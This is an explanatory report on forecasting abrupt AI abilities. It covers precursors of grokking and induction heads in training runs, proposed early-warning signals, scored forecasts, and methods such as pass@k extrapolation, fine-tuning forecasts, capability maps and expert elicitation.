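Annual benchmark scores rarely meet these conditions. The record score on a benchmark cannot fall, and it usually climbs until it nears the maximum, so it has no stable level to return to. The computing power behind AI has grown too quickly to be a good candidate for a slow driver. Ten years of annual scores also give only ten readings. Even if the field had a stable state with a recovery time of two years, the formula would give an error of about 63% in the variance, and the forecaster would still have to divide the record into windows to see any change. Weekly counts of papers or of people using a method would provide more readings, but not a stable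 state or a slow driver. A neural network in training is a more promising subject, because researchers can take thousands of readings from one run and then repeat it.

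## Precursors of abrupt learning inside neural networks

Researchers have searched networks' training checkpoints for precursors, the components or partial abilities that must exist before a full ability can appear. Most of the work concerns two abrupt changes: grokking, the late shift from memorising to generalising, and the formation of induction heads, small circuits in language models that continue a repeated pattern.

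### Hidden progress before grokking

The standard example of grokking is modular addition, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to add on a 113-hour clock. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples.

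They then worked out how the finished network added. It turns each number into an angle, like the hand of a clock, and combines the angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly:

score for c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each k is a frequency, which is how many full turns the hand makes as the number goes from 0 to 113. Every term equals 1 for the right answer. A single frequency would not separate the answers well, since with k = 14 alone, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by 8 scores about 1.4. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and it improved slightly when they removed everything else.

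This gave them two ways to look for the same method at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the method starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies. Removing them does little harm to a network that has only memorised the examples, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the method.

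For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary loss on both seen and unseen sums stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised. This probably happened because of weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, since the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation based on competition between the two methods correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise.

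So the network made progress for about 8,000 epochs while its accuracy curve stayed flat. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to follow only because they had already studied the finished network. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were on any small set of frequencies, which does not require knowing the five. This concentration rose sharply only in the last phase, when accuracy was already jumping. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

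### Induction heads and the part that forms first

If a story mentions a character called Ada Quill, a language model with induction heads gives "Quill" a higher probability the next time "Ada" appears, even if the name appeared nowhere in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads produce this behaviour. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A previous-token head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Ada". The induction head, in a later layer, finds a token whose record matches the current word and copies that token. It has no records to match until the previous-token head exists, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

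Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, models with more than one layer formed induction heads over a short period and became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. A small bump in the loss curve marked this period. When the researchers changed the models' design to shift when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

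Conditions fixed before training partly determine when abrupt learning happens. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length.

Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities appear at random times in small language models. They also tested what the models lacked just before an ability appeared. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the attention patterns were the bottleneck and the rest of the network was nearly ready. Forecasters could not use this test as it stands, because it requires a checkpoint from after the ability appears.

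### Four warning signals from 2026

Several studies from 2026 propose signals that do not require researchers to understand the network's solution first:

| Signal | What researchers compute | Reported warning before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-landscape curvature | Whether the order of two training steps matters | 200 to 112,000 steps |
| Gradient dimensionality | How simulated avalanches grow with the size of the network | 100 to 200 epochs |
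| Spectral entropy | How evenly the network's internal activity spreads over different directions | 1,020 steps on average |
| Spectral heat capacity | Whether losses on different examples rise and fall together | No lead time reported |

An epoch often contains many training steps, and the lead times come from different tasks, so they do not rank the signals.

**Curvature.** Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trains a network on two random batches of examples, A then B, then returns to the starting weights and trains on B then A. The measure is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the two step sizes. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 0.5. Batch A moves it a tenth of the way towards 0, and batch B moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. A then B gives 0.505, while B then A gives 0.495. The difference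 is 0.01 and each step from the starting point has size 0.05, so the measure is 0.01 ÷ 0.0025, or 4. If each batch moved the weight by a fixed amount, the order would not matter and the measure would be zero.

Xu's alarm sounds when the measure reaches at least ten times its early level and a minimum absolute value. Xu tested it on two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In the run-by-run results, the alarm sounded before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. Raising the curvature artificially sped up grokking on both tasks, though not in earlier experiments with modular arithmetic.

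The long lead times are less useful than they look, because the alarm often goes off at about the same step no matter when grokking comes. In two runs of the command task with the same settings, it went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a formula for the lead time, but it depends on the time of grokking, which a forecaster does not know in advance. The false-alarm rate is also unclear. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs, but this means only that none of them grokked, and the alarm may still have gone off. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30 to 50 times in networks that did not grok, well above the tenfold rise that the alarm requires.

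**Gradient dimensionality.** The gradient lists how training would change each weight. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, feeds it into a simulation adapted from a model of earthquakes. The largest tenth of the values each pass part of their size to neighbours in an artificial network, which may set off further transfers. Wang repeats this for networks of several sizes and finds the exponent D in:

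largest avalanche = constant × (number of weights)^D

If D is 1, a network with ten times as many weights has avalanches ten times as large. On modular addition, D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it, or from a factor of about 13 to about 8. In the earlier study, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 on a simple logic task, so a forecaster would need to know which direction to expect. On modular addition, Wang could see D cross 1 only after lining the runs up by the moment each had grokked, and not when plotting them by ordinary training time. The gap between networks that did and did not grok opened earlier, which is more promising, but measuring D requires several networks of different sizes.

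**Spectral entropy.** *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how a network's internal activity varies across 512 examples. Spectral entropy is 1 if the variation spreads evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along one. With four directions holding 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variation, it is about 0.68. On modular addition, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 at grokking. Mixing a tenth of another example's activity into each example's kept the entropy higher and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps.

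The figure of 0.609 is the average entropy at which networks grokked. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks grokked before reaching 0.609, although Truong and colleagues describe it as a threshold that every network crosses first. The 1,020-step lead comes from a separate rule that detects a fast drop in entropy. On a second task, which involved reordering five objects, that rule gave advance warning in only five of ten runs.

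They also offer a formula for the time left:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, this gives about 4,700 steps until grokking. The 95% interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the network might grok at once or after more than 10,000 steps. The reported average error of about 4% applies one step before grokking, when a forecast is no longer much use. A different type of network gave a clear false alarm. Its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it had not generalised after 80,000 steps.

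**Spectral heat capacity.** Hennick and Corlouer expect a new ability to affect many examples at once. They choose a set of examples, record the loss on each one over a stretch of training, and calculate how strongly the losses vary together. This gives a list of eigenvalues, which are the strengths of the separate patterns in which the losses move, and the spectral heat capacity is the variance of that list. Suppose there are two examples, and the loss on each has a variance of 1. If the losses move independently, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and the heat capacity is 0. If their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the heat capacity is 0.64.

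The measure needs only the losses, so it takes little computation. It rose ahead of known transitions in simple linear networks, in grokking, in the formation of induction heads, and in emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. Its main limit is that it depends on the choice of examples. If a network is learning to write a certain kind of program and none of the examples involve programming, their losses may give no sign of it. A random sample covers modular addition well, but a language model has so many possible abilities that a random sample could easily miss the important one, and choosing better examples requires some idea of what the model is about to learn. Losses may also begin to move together when a model learns a skill gradually, so the signal may not mean that a jump is coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence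 Can Be Forecast*, points out that Hennick and Corlouer reported neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate.

### Why the timing may be partly random

Even a good signal cannot give the exact time of a change that depends on chance. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a network can get stuck in a poor solution, like a ball in a valley, until random variation between training batches carries it over the ridge. This would be a first-order transition, which need not show any slowing down beforehand. Their formula for the average wait comes from the theory of chemical reactions:

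average wait = constant × e^(barrier height ÷ noise level)

The noise level is proportional to the learning rate (the size of the training steps) divided by the number of examples in a batch, so a small change in either can greatly lengthen or shorten the wait.

They tested this on a linear network with only 170 weights. From a random start, it found the best solution in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a poorer solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. Across different learning rates, the waiting times closely followed the formula.

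If escape is purely a matter of chance, the hazard is constant, as it was for the mathematical conjectures, and a long wait does not mean that escape is near. Even a forecaster who knew that the average wait was exactly 5,500 epochs could not predict precisely when a given network would escape, because a quarter of networks would escape within about 1,600 epochs and another quarter would take more than 7,600.

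This account, in which a network stays trapped until a chance push frees it, fits modular addition less well. Such a network should show little steady progress, but Nanda and colleagues saw the general method grow over thousands of epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner also deliberately started their linear network in the trap, and a linear network cannot memorise its examples as a transformer does. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues that found no such barrier, and suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

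Chance affects when grokking happens. In five runs by Truong and colleagues with the same settings, it took between 9,200 and 26,500 steps. This does not rule out useful forecasts, because the random start may determine early on how fast a particular network will learn, and an internal signal could then reveal that speed.

### Howe's scored forecasts

Howe tested this possibility by scoring each warning as a forecast. The main experiment trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an invented language in which some sequences repeat. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices, so a forecast based on the settings alone would give the same time for every run.

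Howe set an alarm for the arrival of induction, when the network predicts repeated text much better than new text. Induction counted as having arrived when this advantage reached 2 nats (about seven times the probability on the right token) in two evaluations in a row. The alarm sounded when a score for the strongest previous-token head in the first layer, a component that an induction head needs, reached 0.10.

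The rank correlation between the order in which the alarms sounded and the order in which the networks learned induction was 0.977, where 1 would mean identical orders. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time up to that point. An alarm based on the ordinary training loss, for which Howe chose the best possible threshold in hindsight, had the same correlation. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it sounded 25 steps late, so it detected the event as it happened. The correlation alone would have made the two alarms look equally good at forecasting.

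The early, gradual improvement in copying did not help predict when the abrupt learning would occur (correlation −0.03). A forecaster who watched only the networks' behaviour would have missed the information in the previous-token head.

Howe then used half the runs to set an interval for the forecast and the other half to test it. For the blind tests, Howe fixed and published the rule before training the new networks:

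| Test | What was new | Forecast interval | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seed only | About 300 steps wide | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different invented language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

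The rule changed before the third blind test because Howe had found that a fixed interval between alarm and event would fail if the learning rate or batch size changed. Halving either one made the interval about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84%. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore puts the forecast event between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

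The new rule works under more changes in training, but it is much less precise. In the original 30 runs, every event fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. The fixed interval narrowed this to 300 steps. For a typical alarm at around step 5,500, the proportional interval is almost 1,400 steps wide, which is not much better than using the range from earlier runs. It would be more useful where that range was unknown. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence of reliability, since a rule that was right only 55% of the time would get the same result about one time in 20.

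### Blocked runs and the trap language

Grokking studies often lack good negative cases, because a network that has not grokked may simply need longer. Howe created negative cases by training networks that could not learn induction. Ten saw no repeated sequences, so induction would not have improved their predictions. Five had only one layer, too few for the two-part circuit. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

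This test was easier than Howe had expected. In this simple language, the previous-token head was useful only for copying, so it never formed without repetition. Howe had predicted that it would form anyway and cause false alarms.

Howe therefore built a trap language in which the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction. In ten blocked runs with this language, the previous-token head formed anyway, and the simple rule gave ten false alarms. Induction still required the head, but the head's presence no longer meant that induction was coming. Many other precursors could have this problem, since components often serve more than one ability.

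A combined rule, which sounded the alarm only if the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying both passed their thresholds at the same evaluation, gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where the network could learn induction, the rule put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal alone would not have been enough, because it gave temporary false alarms in two of those ten runs.

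The appropriate rule for each language gave no false alarms in the 33 blocked runs. That is much better evidence than most warning signals have. But if the true false-alarm rate were 9%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. For a rare ability, a rate that high could make most warnings false.

### Measures that failed

Howe also reports many failures, mostly from 466 earlier grokking runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. One forecaster combined several internal measures and gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning on the digit task, about 60% of the delay before generalisation. It lost its advantage when Howe tested it on runs with altered training.

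The weight norm can help predict when a network will grok, because larger weights delay generalisation. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the delay. But some of the altered runs held the norm at levels where ordinary networks never generalise, and a forecast based on the norm gave no warning. The combined forecaster also failed because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, though it was prone to false alarms on lookalike cases. Adding limits on the norm taken from earlier research, rather than fitted to the data, preserved 12,400 steps of warning. This suggests that knowledge of the mechanism transfers better than a fitted threshold.

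On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met Howe's limit of 5% false alarms. Some networks that were blocked from generalising had still built much of the right internal structure, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising. Another measure, which uses the spectrum of internal activity and needs no labelled examples, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a planned confirmation, it raised false alarms on new blocked runs, and Howe found that it had mostly detected the change in training conditions. Spectral entropy and spectral heat capacity differ from that measure in detail, but neither has passed a comparable test.

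### From small models to frontier training

Howe looked for the same sequence in public checkpoints of larger models. In five versions of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, the previous-token head was already forming after about 1.07 billion tokens of training, while induction was almost absent. Both were strong at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Two generations of OLMo, another open family, showed the same order. In OLMo 2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens, and induction had appeared by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion.

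These results support the idea that the precursor appears before induction, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure precisely how long before. All the Pythia versions also learned induction between the same two checkpoints, so Howe could not test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. The models that Baherwani and colleagues studied could help, because they include several runs with different random starts at each size, up to 410 million parameters. Some of these models' abilities appeared much later than induction and at more varied times. A forecaster would first have to find a precursor for one of these abilities, then test it without looking at the later checkpoints.

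Frontier models, the most capable at any time, present harder problems. Researchers knew what an induction head was and which part had to form first, but they have no comparable account of most abilities that would worry a developer, such as planning a long cyberattack. Such an ability may also depend on many components, which a model may be able to combine in several ways. Howe's method can only test a precursor that researchers have already proposed.

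Howe's 118 language-model runs needed only a single consumer graphics card. A frontier developer may train a model of a given design only once, and cannot repeat the run dozens of times to find the usual gap between alarm and event. Blocked runs would also be expensive, because each one means training a model without the data or components that the ability needs. Developers could do both kinds of run with small models, but nobody has shown that the 84% figure holds for larger models or other abilities. If it did, developers would get about nine days' notice of an ability that arrived on day 60 of a training run. That might be long enough to pause and run safety tests, but not to develop a new safeguard.

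The training recipe may also change during a run or between small and large models. Howe recommends rechecking the forecast after any change that could alter the speed of learning. Changes to the model's design can matter too. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, weakened the link between the total weight norm and the timing of grokking.

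Spectral heat capacity needs a model's losses at many training checkpoints, and the other methods need access to its weights, gradients or internal activity during training. Developers have this access, but outside forecasters usually see only the finished model, so they have to compare one model with the next.

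## Signs that the next AI models will gain a new ability

Existing models may all score close to zero on tests of an ability and still differ in ways that help forecast whether the next model will have it. One model may succeed once in 1,000 attempts, learn the task quickly from examples, or do well at related tasks. Researchers have based forecasting methods on each of these differences.

### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

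Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.999^10, or 99%, so a ten-attempt test will almost always give it the same score as a model that can never do the task. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance. If p is the success rate on a single attempt, the general formula is:

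chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), by Hu and colleagues, proposes a method called PassUntil for measuring such small rates. The model repeats a task until it has succeeded once or twice, and the researchers estimate its success rate from the number of attempts. The estimate for a single task is rough. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the model stops at its first success, nine out of ten estimates will fall between about 1 in 50 and 1 in 3,000. Pooling many similar tasks gives a more accurate estimate. A forecaster can then see the rate climbing from one model to the next while ordinary scores are still zero. Berti and colleagues note that PassUntil was tested only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

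Other researchers forecast what the same model will do when it gets many more attempts, which matters for a model with millions of users. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to a small number of attempts, concentrated on the hardest problems. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts on every problem much more accurately than earlier methods did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports similar success in predicting harmful outputs too rare to appear in a test, by extrapolating from the requests most likely to produce them.

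These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of many problems and solves half of them. It may have an even chance on every problem, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the rest. With 1,000 attempts per problem, it would solve nearly all of them in the first case and only half in the second. Adding more problems, with one attempt at each, can't show which case is true.

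In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that the same difficulty generally remains with any fixed number of attempts per problem. They used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem to work out how precisely 16 attempts would have determined the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000. Even with unlimited problems of the same kind, that share would have been uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and the test. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on the mathematics problems fell to about 3%. More attempts can therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the same records, Meta's Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 programming problems.

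### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that an ability appears in weaker models when they are fine-tuned than when they are only given a few examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples makes the ability appear in even weaker models.

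They measure a model's strength by its loss on ordinary text, and describe its score on a task with a flat line that bends upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score without the ability, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. After fine-tuning weak models on different numbers of examples, D, the forecaster fits a second curve, with constants k, α and C:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

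The forecast extends this curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 100. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a model with ten examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning should gain the ability at a loss of 1.9.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made forecasts from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early the forecast could have come:

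| Task | Computation needed to show the ability, relative to computation needed to forecast it |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

If the computation used in large training runs doubled every nine months, these figures would mean 8 to 19 months of warning. Better algorithms would shorten the warning. For abilities that models already have to some degree, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has forecast scores across a thousandfold increase in computation.

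An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large difference in model size. In a second experiment, Snell and colleagues studied a hard programming test on which the best Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear after a further 0.15 nats of improvement, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 nats would be two-thirds of that predicted improvement. Nobody can check this prediction without training a larger model on the same data.

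In the four tests that were checked, the larger models gained the ability, so the results give little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also needs hundreds of training examples, which may not exist for something no person or machine has done. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by combining many skills.

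### Predicting from shared skills

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared public models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks and looked for weighted averages of the scores that captured how the models differed. Three averages accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

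The forecaster then fits an S-shaped curve from a model's factor scores, S₁ to S₃, to its success on the new task:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Suppose a model's success rate on a task is a logistic function of its general skill, x. If x rises steadily from −4 to −2, 0 and 2 over four models, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. Slow progress in general skills can therefore produce a fast rise on one task, which a forecaster can predict if the curve is right.

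Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, using four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The factors predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training computation did. They also published their formulas in May 2024, before some of the models they later tested were released, and the predictions held up well. In a separate test, they accurately predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from models that were more than 10% worse. But some of the weaker models already did slightly better than chance on the emergent tasks, so scores had already begun to rise. The method also needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so it can't by itself predict when a model with those scores will exist.

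Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the missing step by extrapolating general ability over time. They compared six methods on 38 models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and testing it on the best newer ones. Some predicted benchmark scores directly, while others first predicted the general factor or an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

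| Starting point | Direct prediction | Through Elo rating | Through general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Some of these tests extended only two months ahead. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 54% for models in a simple agent program and 87% for models in the best available agent programs. This 33-point gap is several times the typical error, so how people use a model may matter more than the accuracy of the curve. The same researchers expected agents to match experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

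Projecting general ability forward in time is still trend extrapolation, so it can miss a change in how models improve. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their curves to models that improved mainly through more initial training. They warned that OpenAI's o1, which used extra computation to reason before answering, might be the start of faster progress than their method allowed for.

### When only some training runs succeed

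All these methods are meant to find the point at which models gain an ability, but models of the same size can differ by chance in whether they gain it, as in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A forecaster could therefore train many copies of a small model and watch for the first few successes.

In experiments that trained neural networks to add, successes began suddenly. No single-layer network, however wide, could add numbers longer than those in training. Some three-layer networks could, although most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger. The first success in a small network is therefore a warning that larger ones could gain the ability, and the share of runs that succeed shows how likely a single larger run is to gain it.

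A small number of training runs can also miss rare successes. If 5% of runs succeed, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including a success, and a 95% chance takes 59 runs. In the 2026 study by Baherwani and colleagues, all ten runs with 160 million parameters learned to repeat an earlier sequence, as did all ten with 410 million. Even so, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75% at either size.

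A larger model does not always make success more certain. When Zhao and colleagues taught networks to turn statements into questions, most three-layer networks scored around 70% on a test of whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Extrapolating the average score would have missed this split.

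Neither study used the share of successes at small sizes to forecast a larger model, so there is no forecasting error to report. A frontier developer with only one large run would have to combine estimates from small models with signals inside the run, such as those Howe tested.

### Maps of milestones

Some abilities are too far beyond current models for any of these measurements. For these, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest asking experts which advances would have to come first. The experts list the milestones and draw an arrow from one to another if progress on the first makes the second possible or easier. The "canaries", or early warning signs, are milestones that have many arrows leading out of them or that other progress must pass through.

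Their main example is a map of the route to AI that performs as well as an average adult on economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves as an illustration. One part of it looks like this:

| Milestone | Depends on | Arrows leading out |
|---|---|---|
| Compact representations of information | Nothing in this part of the map | 1 |
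| Flexible memory | Compact representations | 4 |
| Reinterpreting old information | Flexible memory | 0 |
| Learning from changing data | Flexible memory | 0 |
| Learning continuously | Flexible memory | 0 |
| Acting where rewards come long after actions | Flexible memory | 0 |

Flexible memory is the canary, or early warning sign, because four other milestones depend on it directly. Compact representations would give an earlier warning, since everything else depends on them indirectly, but more steps would remain before the final abilities arrived. The map has no dates, and Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress after a canary could be too fast to leave time to prepare.

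It is hard to say whether later progress followed the map, because the map includes no test for when an AI system has reached a milestone. For example, a language model can use a fact from much earlier in a conversation even though its weights usually stay the same, and observers could disagree about whether that counts as flexible memory. On the map, mathematical reasoning depends on the ability to attach symbols to ideas and reuse them. AI has since become far better at mathematics, but that supports the map only if the ability to use symbols this way came first and made the improvement possible.

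In the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected, models that did well in one area usually did well in others. This is some indirect evidence that progress was broad, with less sign of one milestone unlocking the next. Some milestones could still depend on others, because more computation may improve performance on all of them at once and hide the dependencies.

Maps work better when researchers can measure each milestone. Even then, a canary (a milestone used as an early warning) can give a false alarm although the map links it correctly to what comes later. The previous-token head gave such a false alarm in Howe's trap language.

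### Unexpected routes and unreleased models

An ability may also arrive by a route that is not on the map. GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, and a map based on its developers' explanation would have made a new model design the milestone to watch, but PaLM did better than chance without one. If experts think there is a 70% chance that an ability will come through a particular canary, even perfect monitoring of that canary would miss the ability 30% of the time.

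Cremer and Whittlestone expect experts to revise their maps as research progresses, and count a milestone as a bottleneck only if there is no other known path to the ability. An unknown path could still exist, so it is better to test for the final ability as well. Repeated attempts and fine-tuning can reveal progress whichever path produced it. Neither approach helps much while the ability is still far away.

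AI companies may also have stronger models than the public can use, which gives outsiders less warning. Suppose a company releases a model every 12 months, after testing each one internally for six. The next model will exist inside the company six months after the current one comes out. If outsiders need two months to make a forecast from the current model, they will finish ten months before the next public release but only four months before the company could use the new ability internally. The notice is even shorter for methods that need a model's weights, because outsiders may have to use a weaker open model. Pimpale and colleagues relied on release dates partly because most leading developers no longer published how much computation they used. Tracking new publications, as Cremer and Whittlestone propose, would also miss work that companies keep private.

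Developers can avoid the delay by running the same tests on their newest models, and they can warn others before release. Outsiders can roughly estimate when an ability will exist inside a company by forecasting the public release from past release dates, then subtracting the usual period of internal testing. This estimate fails if the company changes how long it holds models back or decides not to release one.

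## Asking experts when a breakthrough will come

Some breakthroughs are too far off for tests on existing systems to detect. For these, forecasters often turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Specialists may know things that no data set contains, such as which ideas a laboratory is trying out. But credentials don't guarantee good forecasts. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, so they could not all have been right.

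### Delphi, Cooke's method and tournaments

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each specialist answers alone and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons given, and the specialists may then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser reports the median and the spread. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and the feedback spreads information that only a few participants had. But people may move towards the middle just because most of the others are there, so close agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

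Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to specialists who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these, or soon will, and the specialists don't. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high figure, which should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated specialist should find about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high. The weight is then:

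weight = calibration × information

A specialist's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. A specialist with counts of 1, 8, 9 and 2 has a calibration score of about 0.83. One with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001 and so has almost no influence, however narrow the ranges.

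In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for many events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Tetlock and colleagues called the most accurate 2% of people in one large tournament "superforecasters".

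This kind of scoring works poorly for rare events. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2% chance each year. In a year without it, someone who said 2% scores 0.0004 and someone who said 0% gets a perfect 0. The person who ruled out the breakthrough therefore has the better score in 49 years out of 50, and a tournament lasting a few years would probably rank that person higher. Cooke's method has a related weakness. Its test questions need known answers, so they mostly concern ordinary progress, and people who forecast that well may not be good at forecasting a new idea.

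### Knowing the obstacles better than the ways round them

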